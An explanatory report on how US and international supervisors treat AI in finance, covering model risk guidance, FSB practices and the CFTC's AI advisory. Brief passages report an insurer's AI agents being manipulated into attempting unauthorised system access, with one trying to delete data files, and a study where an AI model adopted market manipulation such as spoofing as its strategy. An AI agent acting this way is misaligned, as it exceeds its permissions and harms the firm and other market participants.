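# Supervisory expectations for AI in financial services: validation, explainability and consistency

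## Who supervises AI in finance and what force their statements have

Public authorities supervise banks, brokers, insurers and market operators to check that they run their businesses safely and within the law. This supervision covers artificial intelligence (AI) much as it covered earlier tools such as the statistical credit score, and many of the relevant laws are older than the technology. In recent years authorities in the United States and abroad have published a series of texts about AI in finance. Most of what the authorities ask for concerns validation (people independent of the developers check that a system is sound and does its stated job), explainability (how far an output can be explained to a human) and consistency (repeating an input yields the same or an equivalent output). How much weight a firm must give each text depends on who issued it and under what power.

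A mid-sized national bank might use two AI systems. When a company asks for a large loan, a loan officer gives a language model the company's accounts and correspondence, and the model drafts the credit memo, the internal document that sets out the case for and against lending. The officer corrects the draft and a credit committee decides. For applications under $50,000, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the applicant is to default, and the bank's software approves or declines the loan based on that estimate, usually before any employee has opened the file.

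### What the bank's systems do

The loan score comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. The bank supplies records of, say, 200,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and whether they repaid. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes. The program then estimates each new applicant's probability of default. If that probability is 4% and the bank declines everyone above 6%, the applicant gets the loan.

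Lenders use several kinds of program for this. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, mentions decision trees and neural networks. Decision trees sort applicants through a chain of simple questions, while neural networks use layered calculations that are much harder to follow. Some banks build their own programs and others buy them, and in some countries smaller lenders develop scores together with AI companies.

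The memo drafter is an example of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. It uses a large language model, which learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of a passage and composes a memo by repeating that prediction. Its output is hard to test because there is no single correct memo to compare a draft with, whereas a bank can check a loan's score against whether the loan defaults. Many such systems also choose among likely words partly at random, so the same accounts can produce two differently worded drafts. A fluent draft can also include a revenue figure that appears nowhere in the accounts.

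An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with limited human direction. The bank's memo system would be an agent if it could choose its own steps as it ordered a credit report, searched the customer database and filed the memo with the committee. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board listed agents among the sources of newer risks. It also found that banks are quickly adopting older forms of AI in credit risk and fraud detection, but are more cautious about letting AI make core financial decisions in customer-facing business, partly because they worry about explainability. By that measure, our bank's loan score is a relatively bold use of AI.

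### Examination, findings and enforcement

US bank supervision starts with the examination. Examiners usually visit a bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have teams assigned to them all year. They request documents, interview staff and pull sample files. At our bank, they might ask for the tests behind the loan score and twenty credit memos with the model's original drafts.

Examiners report their conclusions and ratings to the bank's board. When they find a deficiency, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that requires management to correct it. Nearly all of this is confidential by law, so outsiders seldom learn what examiners told a particular bank about its AI. This is one reason firms read the published texts so closely.

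When a bank breaks a law or engages in what the statute calls an unsafe or unsound practice, its supervisor can escalate to enforcement by imposing a formal order, fining the bank or barring individuals from the industry. A bank that disagrees with its examiners can appeal. *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a February proposal from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), sets out new procedures for appeals against "material supervisory determinations". The OCC said the changes would make the appeals function more independent and efficient.

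Guidance describes what supervisors regard as good practice, but it is not law. Since 2021, each of the bank agencies has had a regulation confirming that it will not criticise or punish a bank for "violating" guidance as such. Guidance still has more effect than its legal status suggests. Suppose examiners find that nobody at our bank has compared the loan score's predictions with actual defaults for three years. They cannot write up a breach of the guidance on models, but they can conclude that the bank is lending without knowing its likely losses, treat that as unsafe, and point to the guidance for an example of what a sound bank would have done.

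### Who can do what

Three federal agencies examine US banks. The OCC supervises national banks, including ours. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined. All three can write rules and bring enforcement actions, but their main text on models is guidance. They issued it jointly in April 2026, the OCC as *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 guidance on models. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, the older text closest to our bank's loan score. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, so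 it does not cover the memo drafter.

The OCC generally moved towards lighter supervision in 2026. *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency*, an OCC release reprinted by Compliance Alliance, lists the new model guidance alongside the removal of "reputation risk" from examinations and relief for community banks. It describes the guidance as clarifying that banks should fit their management of model risk to their own size, complexity and level of risk. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that does cover AI.

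The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes rules for brokers, investment advisers, funds and exchanges, examines firms against them and takes violators to court. Unlike bank guidance, SEC rules are legally binding. For instance, the Market Access Rule of 2010 requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop erroneous orders, whether a person or an algorithm generated them. The SEC does not oversee our bank's small loans, but it would take an interest in AI at a brokerage in the same group.

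The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has similar powers over futures and swaps. Its best-known text on AI is an advisory of December 2024, in which staff reminded exchanges, clearing houses and dealers that their existing obligations apply when they use AI. The commissioners did not adopt it as a rule, and it adds no new duties. Ignoring the advisory would not in itself break the law, but a firm that did so might well break one of the existing rules staff highlighted.

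The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and does not supervise financial firms. Its May 2025 report on AI in financial services covers how well regulators oversee the technology. GAO can ask the OCC how it examines banks and recommend changes, but it cannot order the OCC to make them.

People most often confuse the international bodies in Basel. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is owned by central banks and houses several groups that work on regulation. One, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets standards that its members commit to putting into national law. Another, the Financial Stability Institute, trains supervisors and publishes research on what they do. The Institute's staff write the AI papers that people cite as "BIS guidance", such as a September 2025 paper on explainability. These papers give the staff's own views, and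 no national authority has promised to follow them. They are still useful because the staff have often worked as supervisors and write for other supervisors.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is also based in Basel. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard-setters. The FSB prefaces its reports with the statement that its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". It has no examiners, and its recommendations affect a bank only if the bank adopts them voluntarily or a national authority takes them up.

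Statutes and their implementing rules take precedence over all of these texts. For our bank's loan score, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, matter more than any document about AI. They give an applicant whom the bank declines the right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Addressee | Kind and legal force |
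|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 1974 | US Congress | Lenders | Statute; binding |
| Regulation B | 1975, since amended | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (originally the Federal Reserve) | Lenders | Rule; binding |
| Market Access Rule | 2010 | SEC | Brokers with direct access to trading venues | Rule; binding |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-13, also SR 26-2 | 17 April 2026 | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Banks | Guidance; not binding, but examiners draw on it |
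| Examiner framework on "Super Intelligence" | November 2026 | OCC | OCC examiners | Examination guidance; not a rule |
| Advisory on AI in CFTC-regulated markets | December 2024 | CFTC staff | Exchanges, clearing houses, dealers and other CFTC registrants | Staff advisory; no new duties |
| *Sound Practices* on AI | 10 June 2026 (draft), 15 October 2026 (final) | FSB | Financial institutions of all types | Voluntary practices; not binding on firms or authorities |
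| Paper on AI explainability | September 2025 | Staff of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute | Supervisors | Staff paper; the authors' views |
| Report on AI use and oversight in finance | May 2025 | GAO | Congress and the agencies | Audit report; recommendations only |

### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB's text has the widest reach of those in the table and among the least legal force. The FSB published a draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and the final report on 15 October, with twelve practices for financial firms. Four concern the organisation as a whole, and eight concern particular uses of AI from selection to daily operation. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them from the final report. In paraphrase:

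1. Strategic direction and oversight: senior leaders keep the use of AI in line with the firm's strategy and its appetite for risk.
2. Governance and accountability: it is clear who is responsible for AI and for what can go wrong with it.
3. AI risk management: the firm works AI risks into its existing risk framework and keeps records of where it uses AI.
4. Organisational adaptability: it revisits its skills and controls as the technology changes.
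5. Risk assessment: it judges the importance and risk of each use before launch and again afterwards.
6. Technology selection: it chooses a system that suits the task, the business need and the risk.
7. Data governance: it keeps the data for training, testing and operation accurate, complete and secure.
8. Explainability and transparency: it learns how a system arrives at results, prefers explainable models where they suit, and adds controls where it cannot see enough.
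9. Performance management: it tests systems and goes on monitoring them.
10. Human oversight: it matches the degree of human supervision to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy.
11. Cyber and ICT security: it prepares for attacks that exploit AI or use it.
12. Third-party risk management: it manages its dependence on outside AI suppliers, including the chance that one of them fails.

Explainability has a heading of its own here. Validation and consistency do not, and the closest match for both is performance management.

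Under what the FSB calls proportionality, firms are not all expected to apply the twelve practices with equal force. A large and closely connected institution, or one that uses AI in a critical function, may need stronger safeguards, while a small firm with a low-risk use can do less. In its June draft, the FSB said that some firms might apply only the relevant practices, or modified versions of them. Applying proportionality takes judgement. At our bank, the loan score decides without a human, which is a reason for tight control, but each loan is small. A human reads every credit memo, yet one bad paragraph about a $40 million borrower could cost more than a year of mistakes on small loans. Proportionality does not settle which system deserves the larger testing budget, so the bank has to decide and be ready to defend its answer.

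The FSB's final practices in October cover the same twelve subjects as the June draft, in the same order, and remain voluntary. According to DIGIT, the revisions added more on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. The FSB had asked respondents in June whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as generative and agentic systems. In one case study in the final report, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent attempted to delete data files.

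The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and dealers, replied to the consultation draft in July (GFMA, 2026). Its letter was addressed first to Michelle Bowman, who chairs the responsible FSB committee and is also a Federal Reserve governor. Her two posts suggest one way a non-binding text can affect supervision, because people who help write it in Basel also work for agencies that examine banks.

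Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a client note on the draft, says the practices are likely to influence supervision and advises firms to benchmark their own governance against them. Skadden is a law firm and has some interest in making this forecast. The forecast is plausible for a bank that operates in many countries, where a shared list saves everyone effort, but less clearly true of our bank, whose examiners have their own agency's texts to work from.

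The practices are also limited in scope. When the draft came out, the law firm Orrick (2026) pointed to the FSB's statement that it had not developed them for the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, although some would help firms respond to those risks. A bank worried about attackers using such a model will find general cyber security advice in the list but will need other sources for more specific guidance.

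### Why some American texts refer to "Super Intelligence"

The OCC's November 2026 framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because of a presidential order. Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026, and *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The order requires executive departments and agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

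The change is one of vocabulary. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but an examiner who asks a bank about its SI is using the OCC's sense, which includes our bank's loan score, even though that might be a modest set of decision trees. The lawyer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, the day after the signing, that existing legal definitions have not changed for now. They may still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for federal law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

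Usage is uneven in the meantime. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. An order to executive agencies does not apply to GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch, or to the FSB and the BIS, which are not American bodies. A bank that searches its supervisors' websites for the rules on its loan score will have to try both terms.

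## Which AI systems count as models under US bank guidance

Before 2011, US supervisors had written about bank models piecemeal. The OCC issued guidance on credit scores in 1997 and on validation in 2000, and the Federal Reserve added a letter on market-risk models in 2009. On 4 April 2011 the two agencies published *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers every kind of model and which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, to have people with no stake in a model validate it, and to review every model at least once a year. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get a model changed.

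The opinion article in American Banker ties the guidance to the 2008 crisis, when banks' risk models badly underestimated how much assets would fall together and nobody inside the banks challenged the models hard enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a compatible explanation, attributing the guidance to the growing use of models, driven partly by new capital rules.

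All three agencies have used the same text, SR 11-7, since the FDIC adopted it in 2017. In 2021 the agencies explained how it applied to systems for detecting money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes heavy spending by banks on validation cycles, documentation and separate validation departments, and complaints that examiners applied the text more rigidly than its drafters had intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, and repeated this in its notice of the replacement, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

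### The new definition

On 17 April 2026 the agencies issued the same replacement text under three numbers: SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC and FIL-15-2026 at the FDIC. They withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement on money-laundering systems. The OCC also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative tool that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Most of the definition's wording comes from the 2011 text, so the changes are easy to miss.

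| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | Quantitative method, system or approach | *Complex* quantitative method, system or approach |
| What the tool applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Input | Data, including qualitative inputs and expert judgement | Data; no mention of qualitative inputs |
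| Output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
| Exclusions | Approaches with no quantitative output, though these still need "a rigorous control process" | Simple arithmetic; deterministic rules and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them; generative and agentic AI |
| Size of bank | Any size; in the FDIC's 2017 version, mainly above $1 billion in assets | "Most relevant" above $30 billion in assets |
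| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |

The agencies do not say what makes a method complex. They give spreadsheet arithmetic as an example of something too simple to count as a model, which leaves the status of many other methods unclear. For example, a statistician would consider a three-variable regression simple, although it involves more than simple arithmetic.

The $30 billion threshold also has exceptions. Sullivan & Cromwell note that it matches the OCC's upper limit for community banks, but a smaller bank can still come within the guidance if its models are numerous and complex or if it does business that community banks normally do not. The agencies describe the threshold differently. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance generally does not apply to models at smaller banks without significant model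 risk, whereas the OCC says it applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations. For the rest of this section, we assume that our bank has $45 billion in assets, which is clearly above the threshold.

Once a system counts as a model, how much control it needs depends largely on its materiality, which the agencies now divide into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much is at stake in the model's output, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and the agencies generally regard models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as riskier. A model that forecasts how much cash each branch needs might be immaterial on both counts. The bank could then list it, monitor its performance and occasionally check that its role has not grown. For a material model, the bank would also closely examine inherent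 risk, which rises with complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions.

### What can still bring criticism

The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In its own notice, the FDIC writes that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the joint text has much the same effect, since it preserves the agencies' ability to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank may therefore skip annual validation without breaching anything, but it cannot use the guidance as a defence if a bad model does serious damage.

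A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 changed how serious the damage must be. Under the rule, which the OCC summarises in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention if they could reasonably expect such harm, or if the bank has actually broken a banking-related law, whether or not there is financial harm.

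This weakens the example in the previous section, in which nobody at our bank had compared the loan score with actual defaults for three years. Suppose the small-loan book is $300 million, 8% of borrowers default where the score predicted 4%, and the bank loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar. The error costs about $7 million a year, which an examiner would struggle to call material at a bank that earns $450 million. If the book were $6 billion, the same error would cost $144 million, and the case for a formal finding would be strong. The rule also requires examiners to tailor the threshold, which is lower for riskier banks.

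For the smaller book, examiners could still make a "supervisory observation", an informal comment that does not require the bank to act, or rely on consumer law. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the laws whose breach can support a formal finding. A loan score that leaves the bank unable to give declined applicants accurate reasons could therefore lead to a formal finding, whatever the size of the book. The OCC has proposed to restrict these findings too, by reserving them for "substantive" violations rather than "technical" ones.

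The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap the higher threshold because it could hinder supervision of risks that AI makes worse.

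### Five systems, classified

To classify a system, a bank can first check whether it is generative or agentic AI, which the agencies exclude. If it is neither, the bank checks whether it produces a quantitative estimate, is based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and is complex. The bank then assesses materiality.

Our bank's loan score is clearly a model. Suppose it uses gradient boosting, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The program adds up the trees' outputs for an applicant and converts the sum into a probability, so a sum of −3.18 becomes 1/(1 + e^3.18), or about 4%. The score meets the definition because it uses a complex statistical method to turn data into an estimate. It doesn't generate text or act on its own, and the agencies state that their principles apply to "non-generative,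 non-agentic AI models". Its use in managing credit risk adds to its materiality, which otherwise depends on the size of the small-loan book.

A rules engine that always gives the same answer to the same application and estimates nothing falls outside the definition, but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the "design or use" of its rules. Suppose a bank's software rejects any applicant who went bankrupt in the past two years or whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. If an analyst chose 45% because a regression on past loans showed defaults climbing steeply there, statistics underpinned the design. The bank could still argue that a yes-or-no rule yields no quantitative estimate. That argument is much weaker for a points-based scorecard, where each answer adds points and the total represents a level of risk. I would treat the scorecard as a model and the plain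 cut-off as a rule, and keep the regression behind the cut-off on file. Banks that use rules to flag suspicious payments could once point to the 2021 statement, which said that simple tools looking at a single factor were not models, but the agencies withdrew it without replacing it.

The language model that drafts credit memos is generative AI, which the agencies exclude by name. It would probably fail the definition anyway, because the program calculates probabilities for each next word but the bank uses the text, which is not a quantitative estimate. The same was true under the 2011 definition, so on paper the exclusion changed less for this system than the headlines suggested. In practice, however, supervisors had been stretching the old text to cover such tools. The bank still has a general duty to control whatever it uses, and at a national bank the OCC's examiner framework of November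 2026 also applies.

The guidance is harder to apply when a language model supplies an input to a credit score. For example, a bank might have a language model read each applicant's correspondence and rate the quality of management from 1 to 5, then use that rating as one of thirty inputs to the score. The language model is outside the guidance, but the better reading is that the score is still covered and the ratings count as data. If the generated input made the whole combination exempt as generative AI, a bank could remove any credit score from the guidance by adding one, which the agencies can hardly have meant. The agencies consider input quality when assessing a model's inherent risk, and they expect testing to include a critical review of the data. Validators could have loan officers rate 500 of the same files, compare the two sets of ratings, and repeat the comparison whenever the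 supplier updates the language model. Auditors are already tracing how generative tools affect loan-loss reserves through credit models, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

If the bank instead asked the language model to read the whole file and state the probability of default itself, the output would be a quantitative estimate that does the same job as the loan score, but the system would still be generative and therefore excluded. The agencies do not define "generative" either, so it is unclear where they would put a language model that a bank had retrained to output only a single number.

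The fifth system is an agent on the bank's trading desk. A corporate client emails to ask for a quote on an interest rate swap, a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest payments. The agent reads the email, sends the terms to the bank's pricing model, and replies with a price. The pricing model applies financial theory to market data and is plainly a model, but the agent is excluded. Most of the danger is that the agent will misuse the pricing model, and the agencies warn that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misapplies it. If the client wanted the right to cancel the swap early and the agent used a model built for ordinary swaps, the quote would omit the value of that right even if the calculations were correct. The pricing model's records should therefore name the agent as a user and list the products the model may price. Controls on the agent's own choices have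 to come from outside the model guidance. The OCC (2026) suggests in its framework for examiners that agents be graded by the consequences of failure, and observes that a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only writes drafts.

### Why the agencies left generative AI out

In a footnote, the agencies say they excluded generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman gave a fuller explanation in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May. She said that supervisors had over time applied the old guidance in ways nobody intended, and that AI may need a different approach. The new guidance covers traditional models and basic AI, and she expects other parts of risk management to deal with the rest.

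The main objection is that banks lost their guidance where they most needed it. The opinion writer in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but warns against removing it without a replacement, particularly for agents that pass their outputs to one another, because one error can spread. The OCC's spring risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), gives this objection some support. In it, the OCC expected that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions" and listed validation among the unsolved problems.

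Defenders of the exclusion argue that banks must still control these systems. Under the same footnote, banks' own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, and Sullivan & Cromwell reads it the same way. The second American Banker article calls full validation before launch nearly impossible for systems that suppliers keep updating. On that view, detailed guidance would have quickly become outdated and, in the meantime, kept banks from using AI to defend themselves against attackers who use it freely. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use their existing tools.

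I find the defence half convincing. Constant change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but the 2011 text consisted largely of principles, such as independent criticism and knowing a system's limits, which still apply when a supplier releases a new version. "Novel" was also a generous description in April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The gap has narrowed since. In its November framework, the OCC notes that Bulletin 2026-13 covers non-generative, non-agentic systems and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have acted as well. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Some state officials also want Congress to act, according to Pape (2026)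 in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said that they would ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so. A joint request would normally appear in both the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, and its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 18 November, but neither lists one. In July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

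There are therefore no official questions to report, but Bowman hinted at some in her speech when she asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, and how supervisors should treat AI tools that banks buy from suppliers. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in general, and in November they extended the comment period. In an earlier request, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the agencies asked how firms used and governed AI, what difficulties they met, and whether clarification would help. The replies predate ChatGPT and are of little use on generative systems.

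A request for information imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out in June. After issuing one, the agencies would still need to collect replies and draft a text before banks had anything to follow. Congress could set a deadline. A January discussion draft from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) would give the agencies a year to clarify how model guidance applies to models that make substantial use of AI, and would require them to take public comment first. The agencies adopted the April guidance without taking public comment.

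### Britain and Canada

UK and Canadian supervisors define models differently from the US agencies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, published its model risk principles as SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024 for firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition resembles the 2011 US one but allows a model's output to be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a drafted credit memo can count as model output. The authority also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions, which the US agencies leave out.

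In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued the final version of Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative systems.

If our bank ran the same memo drafter in all three countries, its Canadian arm would have to treat the tool as a model from May 2027. Its British arm would probably have to treat it as a model already if that arm used its own models to calculate capital. The US parent would not have to. The bank would save itself trouble by keeping one inventory based on the widest definition of a model and recording which supervisor's text applies to each system.

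## How the CFTC, SEC and GAO treat AI under existing rules

The model guidance covers banks. Futures exchanges, brokers and investment advisers have no equivalent, and their regulators have mostly answered questions about AI by pointing to existing rules. This approach is usually called technology neutrality, meaning that a rule applies to an activity whatever tool performs it. Lending laws, for example, apply whether a lender decides with pencil and paper or with an AI model, a comparison that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes from the Congressional Research Service. In June 2024 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, told its members that it intends its rules to be technology neutral and that they apply to generative AI.

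The case for leaving the rules unchanged has three premises. The first is that duties attach to the activity, so a firm that hands a task to an AI system still has the same duties. The second is that those duties are specific enough for the firm to work out what it must do with the system. The third is that supervisors can see whether the firm has done it. If all three are true, a separate AI rule would add cost and soon go out of date.

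A premise can hold for one rule and fail for another, so it is worth going through the duties one at a time. A speed limit works equally well for petrol, electric and self-driving cars, but a duty to keep both hands on the wheel makes no sense in a self-driving car, even if the wording is the same for all three.

### The CFTC staff letter

The CFTC (2024) published Letter 24-17 on 5 December. In it, staff of four divisions went through the life of a derivatives trade and, at each point where AI might be used, named a rule that already applied. They took their definition of AI from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which describes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition covers both surveillance models and chatbots, so the letter, unlike the bank guidance, does not exclude generative AI. President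 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the letter gives the definition in full, so it still makes sense without the order.

Many of the duties are "core principles", short requirements in the Commodity Exchange Act that an exchange or clearing house must meet but has some freedom in how it does so. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a table that matches the uses of AI to the rules.

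| Firm | What AI might do | Existing duty that staff cited |
|---|---|---|
| Futures exchange | Predict trades in order to allocate computing capacity and cut message delays | Core Principle 9: a competitive, open and efficient market that protects price discovery |
| Futures exchange or swap trading venue | Detect wash trades, front-running and other abuse | Core Principles 2, 4 and 12 (exchanges) or 2, 3 and 4 (swap venues): enough compliance staff and resources for surveillance and real-time monitoring |
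| Exchange, swap venue or trade repository | Run any automated system, whether home-made or bought | Core Principle 20, Core Principle 14 or Regulation 49.24: accepted standards of reliability, security and capacity, with advance notice to staff of material changes |
| Clearing house | Detect cyber intrusions; check and update computer code | Core Principles B, D and I: financial resources, risk management and system safeguards |
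| Clearing house | Review members' compliance with its rules; answer them through a chatbot | Core Principles C and D: admission standards and monitoring of credit exposure |
| Clearing house | Check data, net positions and find failed trades | Core Principle E: timely settlement and limited exposure to settlement banks |
| Swap dealer | Calculate and collect margin on uncleared swaps | Regulation 23.152: collection of initial margin |
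| Commodity pool operator | Update disclosure documents; prepare account statements | Part 4 of the regulations: disclosure and reporting to investors |
| Futures broker | Account for customers' money | Part 1 of the regulations: separation of customers' funds from the firm's own |

Staff warned firms not to treat the letter as a compliance checklist. They expected firms to assess the risks of the AI they use, update their controls, and review each adoption for compliance as they would any other material change to their systems. Firms remain responsible when they buy the AI from a supplier, and regulation 39.18(d)(2) makes this explicit for clearing houses.

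The letter's premise that duties attach to the activity is persuasive. A pool operator that uses a language model to draft its investors' statements still owes them accurate statements.

### Testing, explanation and predictable behaviour

Staff wrote much less about how a firm would know that its AI meets the duty. They came closest to a testing requirement in saying that swap dealers must confirm the "adequate performance" of an AI system that helps collect margin, but they did not define "adequate". For exchanges, they listed seven areas of risk that controls should cover, including "systems development and quality assurance", but named no particular test.

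How much this matters depends on the rule behind the example. For initial margin, the collateral a dealer collects to cover its losses if the other side of a swap defaults, "adequate performance" has a fairly exact meaning because the CFTC had already written a rule about models. That neighbouring rule, Regulation 23.154, has governed the models that calculate margin for non-bank dealers since 2016 (bank dealers follow similar rules from their own supervisors). The margin has to cover the likely loss over ten days in 99% of cases. The dealer needs approval for its model, and must arrange independent validation and compare the model's estimates with actual outcomes. An AI system that calculates margin would have to pass the same test. If losses exceed the margin in 6 of 100 ten-day periods, where the target is 1, the system has failed, whatever type of model it uses.

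No such rule covers surveillance. Suppose an exchange tests a new AI tool on 200 known wash trades, in which a trader secretly trades with itself to make a market look busy. The exchange's old rule-based software catches 150 of them. The AI catches 170 but misses 20 that the old software caught. The exchange might switch to the AI, keep the old software, or pay to run both and catch 190. It could defend any of these choices under the core principles, which call for adequate surveillance resources. The system-safeguards rules require exchanges to test automated systems regularly for reliability, security and capacity, so a tool could pass without detecting any wash trades.

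Staff did not mention explainability in the letter, although they had asked the public about it in the January 2024 request for comment that led to it. The omission does little harm in surveillance, where the tool only points to suspicious trades and investigators then build a case from the trading records. It matters more when a clearing house uses AI to judge whether a member still qualifies for membership, because a member that fails will want to know why.

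The letter also sets no standard for predictable behaviour. The closest term is "reliability", which in the system-safeguards rules mostly concerns whether a system stays up and does its job under load. A clearing house's chatbot might be reliable in that sense even if it gave two members different answers to the same question about collateral.

### Rules that depend on intent

Technology-neutral rules are harder to apply to AI when a violation depends on intent as well as conduct. The Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. For example, a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts posts bids for 2,000, waits for the false demand to push up the price, sells, and cancels the bids. GAO cites a study in which an AI model arrived at market manipulation as its best investment strategy without being programmed to manipulate. If a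 trading agent learned to spoof this way, it would affect other traders just as a human spoofer would, but there might be no person who intended to cancel the bids, and it is doubtful that a program can have intent in the legal sense.

The CFTC could fall back on Regulation 166.3, which requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently. A firm can violate it without intent. But the rule does not cover unregistered firms, and some firms that trade only their own money do not have to register. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required many of these firms to register and would have set testing standards for trading algorithms. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption. In Letter 24-17, CFTC staff discussed abusive trading only as something that exchanges might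 use AI to detect.

### The CFTC since the letter

The CFTC does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced Letter 24-17, and its later work on AI has consisted of consultation. In March 2026 it set up an Innovation Task Force to help develop a clear regulatory framework for AI and autonomous systems, crypto assets and prediction markets (April release, reprinted as Mondo Visione's *CFTC Announces Innovation Task Force Staff*, 2026). An advisory committee of industry representatives discussed the same three subjects on 20 August (Cooley, *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*, 2026). In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables, starting on 28 October with AI and "agentic finance", in which AI agents carry out transactions for people or firms.

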